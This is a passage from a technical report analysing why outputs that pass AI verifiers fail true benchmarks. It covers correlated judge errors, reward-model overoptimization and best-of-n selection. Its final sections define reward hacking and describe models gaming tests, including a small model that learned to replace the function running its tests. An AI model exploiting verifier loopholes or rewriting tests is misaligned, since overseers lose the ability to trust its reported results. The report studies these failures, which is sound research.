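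The scores show that the verifier is useful, but a wide spread across different wrong answers is not evidence of randomness. A verifier that always catches arithmetic slips and always misses a forgotten case would also produce a wide spread. The usual way to distinguish random errors from systematic ones is to score the same answer again, and a reward model of this kind gives the same text the same score every time, apart from rounding. Its errors may be irregular from one answer to the next, but scoring an answer again would not average them out.

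The pooled figures also mix easy and hard questions, so they don't show how well the verifier chooses between answers to the same question. They don't show the failure rate among the highest-scoring answers either. Right answers cluster near the maximum score of 1, but the failure rate there also depends on how many wrong answers score that high.

A second experiment provides stronger evidence for improving the verifier. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, ran loops of up to 20 rounds in which a model writes a solution, a verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the model revises it. With the untrained Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. They then trained the verifier to imitate a copy of itself that could see a reference solution. When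 the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained one were three to five times as likely to be correct. On the hardest science questions, final accuracy was 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. Some of that gain came from better explanations of what was wrong rather than better verdicts.

This supports the advice to strengthen the verifier, but not the view that the gap is noise. The verifier learned from the reference solutions to find flaws it had been missing, which is different from averaging out random mistakes. Strengthening the verifier can be the right response even when its errors are systematic, provided the new verifier has information the old one lacked.

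### What the theorem leaves out

The Variance Inequality sets the bias *b* to zero. With bias included, the average uphill gain is

$$\eta\left(a\lVert g\rVert^2 + \langle g, b\rangle\right).$$

If the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first, the update lowers *F* on average, at least for small steps. Reducing *σ*²_V does not change the update's average direction. Blind spots are the obvious source of such a bias, so the theorem excludes them by assumption.

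The result on averaging judges is even stricter, because it requires each judge's error to average zero for every individual output. A deterministic verifier makes the same error on an output every time, so its error averages zero only if it is zero. Visible unit tests are the clearest example. Chojecki counts a fixed test suite as nearly noiseless because the result of running it is predictable. The suite in the earlier example of 1,000 patches has no noise in this sense, yet 20.6% of the patches it accepts are wrong. AlphaZero's verifier worked so well because the rules of Go define winning, in addition to being deterministic.

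A defender could reply that errors need to cancel only across a batch, not for each output. This holds if a reward model overrates some wrong answers and underrates others with no pattern that the generator can learn, because the errors then act as noise in the update and a larger batch averages them out. But errors tied to a recognisable feature, such as a missing case that no visible test covers, don't average out, because every output with that feature pushes the generator in the same direction.

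Self-checking shows the difficulty with this view. Chojecki argues that when one model both answers and judges, the verification noise is about as large as the generation noise and improvement usually stalls. That calculation assumes that the judge is almost perfectly aligned with the benchmark, but Chojecki warns elsewhere in the paper that such a judge inherits the generator's blind spots. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of noise are uncorrelated, which is probably false when one model produces both.

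The paper suggests running the judge at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output less random. This makes verdicts more consistent, but the judge may then consistently accept some wrong answers.

### What correlated judges do

Suppose each judge's error has variance *σ*² and any two judges' errors have correlation *c*. The variance of the average of *k* judges adds up *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances and divides by *k*²:

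$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)c\,\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second part. At *c* = 0.3, ten judges leave 37% of a single judge's error variance, instead of the 10% they would leave if their errors were uncorrelated, and no number of judges gets below 30%. The next table applies this to the section's opening example, in which 70% of outputs fail and a single judge's score has a correlation of 0.5 with S.

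| Judges | Error variance left, independent | Top tenth that fail | Error variance left, *c* = 0.3 | Top tenth that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 35% | 100% | 35% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 53% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 37% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 30% | 16% |

The correlation may be higher than 0.3 for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The average correlation *c* between two judges' errors was 0.39. Dividing the number of judges *k* by 1 + (*k* − 1)*c* gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative, which was 2.18 for this panel.

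The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best single member, at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the right answers.

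Annotator disagreement explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, though the annotators may have been divided on some of those 51 items, which would make the "right" answer debatable. Kohli again found about two effective votes on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, a task much closer to what an internal verifier does.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for labelling products in online shops. Its 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 independent votes. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so averaging correlated judges can be worthwhile.

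Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones had more correlated errors. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

### Choosing a verifier from another family

If models from one family share mistakes, a natural precaution is to take the verifier from another. How much this helps depends on how often both models accept the same wrong output. If they accept wrong outputs at rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ and their errors have correlation *c*, that share is

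$$f_1 f_2 + c\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20% of wrong outputs and their errors are independent, 4% of wrong outputs are accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while leaving the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derived this formula and tested it with 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true. Most of their comparison used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another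 type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This partly supports the noise view's advice, since a more accurate verifier helped more than a less similar one. However, the statements were fixed in advance, and models may share more errors when one judges what another has written.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied that situation with 37 models and nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to science questions. Models judged their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models in other families. The main measure was "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In this report's terms, that is the failure rate of all outputs minus the top-score failure rate.

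Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Across 132 pairs of different models, the verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

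Lu and colleagues suggest that one reason self-checking adds so little is that some models already check their work while writing a solution. They searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. The wrong answers that remain have already passed the model's own checks, so another check by the same model is likely to miss them too.

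Part of the difference in gains, though, comes from how many answers were right before filtering. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, filtering raises accuracy by 26 points when 30% of the answers are right, but by only 6 points when 90% are. A strong model's answers are mostly right, so it gains little from judging them even if it has no bias towards them. The higher rate of false acceptance is better evidence of bias because it does not depend directly on how many answers are right.

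That rate can also rise with the strength of the generator, independently of family. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. To compare generators fairly, they kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer per problem from each. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

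The examples that Zhou and colleagues examined suggest why. Weak models contradicted themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong generator, so some of the apparent self-preference in Lu and colleagues' results may come from the difficulty of catching strong models' mistakes. The link with similarity doesn't fully separate these two explanations, because strong models may also write similar solutions.

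Either explanation counts against the noise view, since purely random errors would occur at about the same rate for every generator. A stronger verifier did not remove the errors in these experiments. When Zhou and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier, the improvement was largest for weak and medium generators on problems of medium difficulty. Both verifiers accepted many of the wrong answers generated by Qwen2.5-72B, and on the reasoning problems the smaller verifier caught more of them than GPT-4o did.

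## The view that selection seeks out verifier errors

When a verifier's errors average to zero over all outputs, they still average above zero over the outputs a system keeps, because overrated outputs are more likely to rank near the top. This happens even if the generator has learned nothing about the verifier. If this effect explains most of the gap between V and S, the remedy is to select less strictly or to discount high scores.

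The idea is older than language models. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. Decision analysts call a narrower effect the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

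### Why the chosen output disappoints

Suppose that V = S + E, where the error E is independent of S, and both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. This verifier is unbiased in the usual sense, since outputs of quality S receive an average score of S. But a user sees the score and has to infer the quality. The expected quality of an output that scores *v* is

$$E[S \mid V = v] = v \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Var}(E)} = \frac{v}{2}.$$

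An output that scores 3 therefore has an expected quality of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general formula and interprets it to mean that selection pressure is divided between quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

Selecting from more outputs widens the gap between V and S. The best of 4 outputs by V has an average V of 1.46 and an average S of 0.73. The averages are 3.31 and 1.66 for the best of 64, and 4.58 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000. Because S also rises, the curse in this example makes V overstate S but never leads to a worse choice.

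Halving every score would correct the forecast of S, but the ranking would stay the same, so the system would submit the same output. A correction changes the choice only if the verifier is more reliable on some outputs than on others. Suppose a short answer scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.5, and a long one scores 3 with an error variance of 2. Their expected qualities are 1.67 and 1.0, so the short answer is the better choice despite its lower score. Most verifiers don't provide an error variance, so best-of-n cannot make this adjustment.

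### Selection pressure on one fixed sample

To compare light selection with heavy selection, researchers usually compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the selected outputs from the generator's ordinary ones. For a new distribution *P* and an original distribution *Q*, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

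If we keep only the top fraction α of outputs ranked by V, each surviving output becomes 1/α times as likely as before. The logarithm in the formula is then log(1/α) for every surviving output, so its average is also log(1/α). This average is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats when we keep the top tenth and 4.6 nats when we keep the top hundredth.

The quantiles used to define the failing set can also be used to study optimization. An evaluator with a fixed sample of outputs, and V and S for each, can sort the sample by V and compute the failure rate among the top half, tenth and hundredth. The evaluator can then plot these rates against log(1/α) to see how failures change with selection pressure, without generating or training anything new. The sample size limits how far the curve extends, because the top 0.1% of 10,000 outputs is only ten outputs.

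The next table gives this curve for the example above, with a pass mark on S that 70% of all outputs fail.

| Share kept | KL divergence (nats) | Average V | Average S | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Top 50% | 0.7 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 49% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 17% |
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 3% |
| Top 0.1% | 6.9 | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.5% |

The average overrating, V minus S, rises from 0 to 2.38, while the failure rate falls almost to zero. A growing gap between the two scores is therefore not evidence that failures are becoming more common. Selection would make failures more common only if the verifier's errors were distributed differently from those here.

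The divergence for best-of-n is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 3.2 nats for *n* = 64 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. For large *n*, this is about the same divergence as keeping only the top 2.7/*n* of outputs. The two procedures still select different outputs, because best-of-n sometimes draws a poor batch and submits the best of it.

### Overoptimization curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how S changes as selection gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the "gold" reward, served as S. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. The proxies' scores served as V. The generator was a version of GPT-3, and they optimized its responses against each proxy using either best-of-n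 or reinforcement learning.

As selection increased, the gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, and let *R* be the gain in the gold score. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(A - B\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(A' - B' \log d).$$

(The paper calls these coefficients α and β, but those letters denote shares here.) *A* is the initial rate of gain, and *B* determines how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *A*/(2*B*), where the gain is *A*²/(4*B*). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If *A* were four times *B*, for example, S would peak at 4 nats, or about *n* = 150, and would return to its starting level only at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. A system that overshoots the peak of such a curve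 therefore loses part of its gain long before it does worse than no selection.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. Larger proxies had a smaller *B*. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. They looked much more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score.

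The fall in S is the important result because ordinary noise cannot produce it. Gao and colleagues note that if the errors were independent and normal, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score indefinitely. They use an existing classification of Goodhart effects. In the "regressional" kind, selection picks up noise along with quality, as in the worked example, so the gain is smaller than V predicts. In the "extremal" kind, selection reaches unusual outputs where the link between V and S no longer holds. For example, if longer answers are better within the reward model's training data, the model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in *A* mostly to regressional effects and the loss through *B* mostly to extremal ones.

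That attribution is an interpretation of two fitted numbers, and the experiment did not test it directly. The gold judge was also a neural network with the same architecture as the proxies. If the gold judge and a proxy shared some errors, selecting by proxy score could exploit them without lowering the gold score, and the curves would understate the loss that human judges would see. But the best-of-n result is strong evidence for the selection view's central claim, because S fell even though the generator never changed.

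Later work has found the same rise and fall, but the exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and used a model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, as S. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula.

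Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of training data can support. In their theoretical model, true qualities are normal with standard deviation *σ*, and the system learns about them only through pairwise comparisons. If *K* is the KL divergence and *m* is roughly the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt, then

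$$\text{gain in } S \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2m)\}}.$$

The part with *K* holds for any method of selection, including one with a perfect verifier. The part with *m* caps how much can be learned from the data, so once *K* passes log(1 + 2*m*), further selection cannot raise the limit. With 1,000 relevant comparisons, this happens at 7.6 nats, or about *n* = 5,400. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the limit slowly, and doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

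Their experiment updated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached under best-of-n. This peak grew almost exactly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the total number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, log *M* explained 99.0%, and *M* itself explained 57.1%. The results for that proxy therefore barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms, although √(log *M*) fit the larger proxies better. Random label noise in a third of the comparisons left the general shape intact.

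### Rare large errors and heavy tails

A small change to the worked example makes selection harmful. Suppose the verifier adds 10 points to one in every 1,000 outputs, chosen at random. (Marking all the others down by about a hundredth of a point would keep it unbiased.) The failure rate rises only from 17% to 18% in the top 10% of outputs, but from 3% to 10% in the top 1%. In the top 0.1% it is 70%, the same as for outputs picked at random, because almost all of those outputs ranked that high only because of the 10-point error.

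The failure curve now falls and then rises sharply. An evaluator who checked only the top tenth would have no warning of the rise. Best-of-*n* is also more likely to encounter the same errors as *n* grows, since a batch of 10 outputs contains one of them 1% of the time, a batch of 100 about 10%, and a batch of 1,000 about 63%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, again write the score as true quality plus error. They prove that the outcome in the limit depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

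One of their theorems concerns selection above a threshold, which is the same operation as keeping the top share α. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with quality, the average S of the outputs above the threshold approaches the average S of all outputs as the threshold rises. In the limit, selection is no better than none, because a very high total is most likely due to a single enormous error. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, the average S instead grows without limit.

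Another theorem in the paper concerns the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. If V is heavy-tailed, some generator has an arbitrarily high average V and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. When quality is light-tailed, such a generator may be no better than the original on S.

If V is heavy-tailed, a generator can greatly raise its average V with little KL divergence from its original output distribution by occasionally producing outputs with extremely high scores. Suppose the probability that V exceeds *t* is 1/*t*², so that one output in a million scores above 1,000. Producing such outputs 1% of the time would raise the average by at least about 10, with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Producing scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs would raise it by about as much, with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. If V were normal with a standard deviation of 1, any method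 of raising its average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

These statements describe what a generator could do. Kwa and colleagues note that the policies in the proof are only one family among many that score well, and that training may never find them. The evidence on tails is also fairly reassuring. The researchers found that the scores Starling 7B, a reward model, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with very high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

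A light-tailed score suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it. Some of the theorems also require errors to be independent of quality, which is unlikely for real reward models. A bounded score doesn't remove the problem either. Scores from 1 to 10 can't have a heavy tail in the technical sense, but a judge using that scale can still give a 10 to one bad answer in a thousand. At any realistic amount of selection, the result depends on whether rare errors outnumber good outputs at the very top of the ranking.

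Best-of-n avoids the severe form of the result because it cannot make any output more than *n* times as likely as it was. In the example with a tail of 1/*t*², raising a one-in-a-million event to 1% would take *n* of at least 10,000, which is a large and visible amount of selection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for scores whose tail probability falls at least as fast as exp(−*t*^θ), up to a scale factor. A θ of 2 corresponds to normal-like tails, and anything below 1 allows heavy ones. For these scores, the average V under best-of-n can grow no faster than about (log *n*)^{1/θ}, which is the square of log *n* when θ = 0.5.

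The proof replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalizes large changes in probability more severely. It does not cover tails as heavy as 1/*t*², for which the average top score grows like √*n*. It also bounds only V and guarantees nothing about S. Under heavy-tailed errors, the output that best-of-n picks can still drift back to average quality as *n* increases, as the threshold theorem implies. The bound rules out an explosion in V from a negligible amount of selection, which is not enough for a developer who cares about the failing set.

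### The ceiling on resampling

A pass-or-fail verifier gives every passing output the same score, so selection has no unusually high scores to exploit. Resampling can still fail badly, because the search stops at the first output that passes, even if that output is wrong.

Take one task on which a single attempt is right with probability *p*, and assume that the verifier accepts every right output and a share *f* of wrong ones. With unlimited attempts something always passes eventually, so the chance of ending with a right output is one minus the top-score failure rate:

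$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

With *f* = 0.05, which would be a good test suite, the ceiling depends heavily on the task:

| Right on a single attempt | Right with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 2% | 29% |

The hardest tasks are the ones for which people most want to resample, and they have the lowest ceilings.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with each problem's basic tests as the verifier and a much larger suite as the external test. They generated at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. From these they estimated each model's accuracy with unlimited attempts. For several of the weaker models, this estimate was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

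Stroebl and colleagues read ten randomly chosen wrong programs that had passed the basic tests and found ordinary mistakes. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers, which the tests didn't catch because they contained only integers. Another lost duplicates when sorting. These cases fit the idea of an honest generator, since nothing in them suggests that the model aimed at a gap in the tests. It wrote many programs, and the stopping rule kept some whose bugs the tests happened to miss.

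Their second experiment penalized such mistakes. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. They did not count compute against the score. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. If the penalty is large enough, the best number is zero.

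It may seem odd that extra attempts get worse, given that each is independent of the last. The explanation is that tasks differ. Easy tasks usually pass within a try or two, so the tasks still waiting for a third or fourth attempt are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B with a simple model in which 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of attempts right, and the rest are hard, with 13% right. The basic tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. These figures imply the following:

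| Attempt | Tasks whose first accepted program comes on this attempt | Share of those programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 16% |
| 2 | 15% | 42% |
| 3 | 7% | 58% |
| 4 | 4% | 62% |

If a mistake does *r* times as much harm as a success does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while the share in the last column is below 1/(1 + *r*). At *r* = 1 the limit is 50%, so the system should stop after two attempts. At *r* = 4 the limit is 20%, so it should stop after one. At *r* = 8 even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

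The mix of tasks also lowers the overall ceiling. This model gets 56% of single attempts right, and using that average in the formula gives a ceiling of 84%. Calculating the ceiling separately for each group gives 96% for the easy tasks and 37% for the hard ones, or 72% overall. A developer who uses average accuracy will therefore overestimate the benefit of resampling. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

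The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and short Python functions no longer challenge the best current models. A model that gets 98% of them right on the first try has a ceiling above 99%, even at the 31% false acceptance rate that Iyengar measured for GPT-4o's wrong programs. The same arithmetic now matters for larger tasks, such as the compilers and databases in *SpecBench*.

Coding agents now usually read the failed test and revise their program, whereas the study's models started afresh each time. An agent's attempts are therefore not independent, and both *p* and *f* can change from one to the next. The test output may lead the agent to the real bug, which would raise the ceiling, or to a narrow patch for the visible case, which would lower it.

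### Ways to limit selection

One response to the selection view is to combine several reward models. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ensembles reduced overoptimization, including a paper with the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" in its title. If one of five models overrates an output by 10 points and the others score it correctly, the average is 2 points too high, but the lowest score is not inflated. Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism because it treats disagreement between the models as a reason for doubt. It doesn't help when all five make the same mistake, and language models acting as judges often share mistakes.

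Another reply is to stop at the right point. Khalaf and colleagues express the expected quality under best-of-n through *Q*(*u*), the average quality at quantile *u* of V, and look for the *n* at which it stops rising. That is where

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor 1 + *n* log *u* is positive only for roughly the top 1/*n* of outputs and negative for the rest. Increasing *n* therefore helps as long as those top outputs are good enough compared with the others. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation using a sample of outputs that have both scores.

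They also claim to prove a theorem meant to guarantee that the search is simple: for any bounded measure of quality, S under best-of-*n* either moves in one direction as *n* grows or reverses direction exactly once. This is too strong. Suppose outputs are correct if their V scores fall between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or in the top 0.001%, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy is then about 10% with one output, 95% with 50, 10% with 10,000, and nearly 100% with a million, so it reverses direction twice. The claim holds for best-of-*n* if *Q* changes direction at most once. Most real verifiers may well meet that condition over the range of *n* used in practice, but this needs to be checked against the data.

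Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer rule. *Soft best-of-n* draws *n* outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(*λ*V). A very large *λ* gives ordinary best-of-n, and with *λ* = 0 the verifier has no effect. In one test, with 60,000 responses to a single prompt, they made the proxy score run opposite to the true score within the proxy's top 5% and agree with it elsewhere. With a well-chosen *λ*, soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once *n* reached about 50. In a second test, they trained small reward models on preferences with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where S rose and then fell, tuning *n* or *λ* recovered the peak. For a proxy that always conflicted with the true score, the best setting was *λ* = 0.

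Both remedies need some true scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked what a system can guarantee without them. Let *ε* be the verifier's root-mean-square error over the generator's ordinary outputs, and let *C* measure how rarely the generator produces good outputs, with larger values meaning more rarely. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-n falls short of a good policy by at most about

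$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The first term shrinks with *n* because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good output. The second grows because selection can make any output up to *n* times as likely. Selection can therefore multiply the mean squared error by up to *n*, and the typical error by up to √*n*. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss does grow this fast, with rare outputs that the verifier badly overrates, like the 10-point errors above.

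Balancing the two terms gives a best *n* proportional to (*C*/*ε*)^{2/3}. Cutting the verifier's error to an eighth of its original value would make the best *n* four times as large and reduce the bound on the loss to a quarter. This is a worst-case calculation, and best-of-n does much better with normal errors.

Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, uses *n* only to set the amount of computation and controls selection with a separate setting. It computes a threshold from the scores in a batch, discards outputs below it, and accepts each remaining output with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. This limits how much more likely any output can become, regardless of *n*, so the method's guaranteed quality does not fall as *n* grows.

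The experiments support the theory mainly for a weak verifier. With Phi-3-Mini generating 8,192 answers per question, best-of-n using OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, lowered accuracy on GSM8K school maths problems by 5.6% compared with no selection. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With two larger reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, and best-of-n was very slightly ahead. Many of the differences on other tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, which used the best value of its setting while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 answers. A developer who chose a smaller *n* would have avoided some of the loss.

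Huang and colleagues suggest that well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal for tasks with only right and wrong answers. The practical advice for many coding and maths systems may therefore be simply to score a sample of outputs on both V and S, find the selection strength at which the failure rate stops falling, and select no harder than that. Turning this limit into a statistical guarantee takes further work, and the guarantee holds only for the generator that produced the sample, because training changes the generator and therefore the errors that selection can find.

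## The view that models learn to exploit the verifier

Training against a verifier reinforces whatever passes it. Suppose a coding model can pass the visible tests either by solving the problem or by exploiting a flaw in the tests, and it uses the exploit in one attempt in 1,000. On a problem the model solves half the time, exploits make up 0.2% of passing attempts, so training mostly rewards real solutions. On a problem the model never solves, every rewarded attempt is an exploit. The same exploit may also work on every problem with that kind of test, whereas a correct solution to one problem may not help with the next. After enough training, the model may use the exploit even on problems it could have solved.

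On this view, some of the outputs that pass the verifier and fail the benchmark result from behaviour the generator learned in training. This is a stronger claim than the explanations based on noise and selection, which require only that the generator makes mistakes. If the generator exploits the verifier, its mistakes depend on that verifier, and a model trained against a different one would make different mistakes.

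### Definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a system's rule for choosing what to do, which for a language model is its distribution over outputs. Let *J*_V(π) be the average verifier score of a policy π, and *J*_S(π) its average true quality. The two measures are "hackable" if there are two policies with

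$$J_V(\pi) < J_V(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_S(\pi) > J_S(\pi').$$

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans three equally valuable rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the second policy does twice as much good. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no fixed list of rooms produces such a reversal, but a robot that can act at random can still produce one. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all random policies, two measures are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same score.

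Almost every real verifier is therefore hackable, and the definition doesn't predict whether training will lead to the harmful change. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too strict a standard and instead compare the optimized system with a base policy, such as the model before optimization. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than the base policy achieved. The two definitions give different results for the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, in which S rose and then fell. Any step past the peak meets the condition of Skalse and colleagues, but the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues requires S to fall below its starting level.

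Both definitions compare policies, so neither can classify a single program as a hack. They also exclude cases that most people would want to count as reward hacking. Suppose training raises the visible pass rate from 40% to 70% and the hidden pass rate from 35% to 38%. Because S has gone up, neither definition counts the change as reward hacking, even if most of the new passes are exploits.

Most of the literature on language models uses "reward hacking" more loosely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) applies it to any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but isn't the intended behaviour. Organizations that test models usually say "cheating" instead. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 report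 from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines it as actions that break the rules or go outside the task's scope, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

The US standards agency NIST uses a broader definition. It holds that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke a rule or understood that intent. This definition is sensible for an evaluator, because exploiting a loophole spoils the measurement whatever the model understood, and puts models that do the task as intended at a disadvantage.

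It also departs furthest from the formal definition. NIST mentions agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, that found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. An agent that copies the real fix has cheated in NIST's sense, but its patch is correct, so S does not fall and the patch is not in the failing set.

### Exploits that appeared during training

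In an experiment with LeetCode programming problems, a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit a loophole. The researchers rewarded it for passing each problem's tests, but its answer could replace the function that ran them. The prompt named the function without mentioning the loophole. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own version of the test but failed the real ones.

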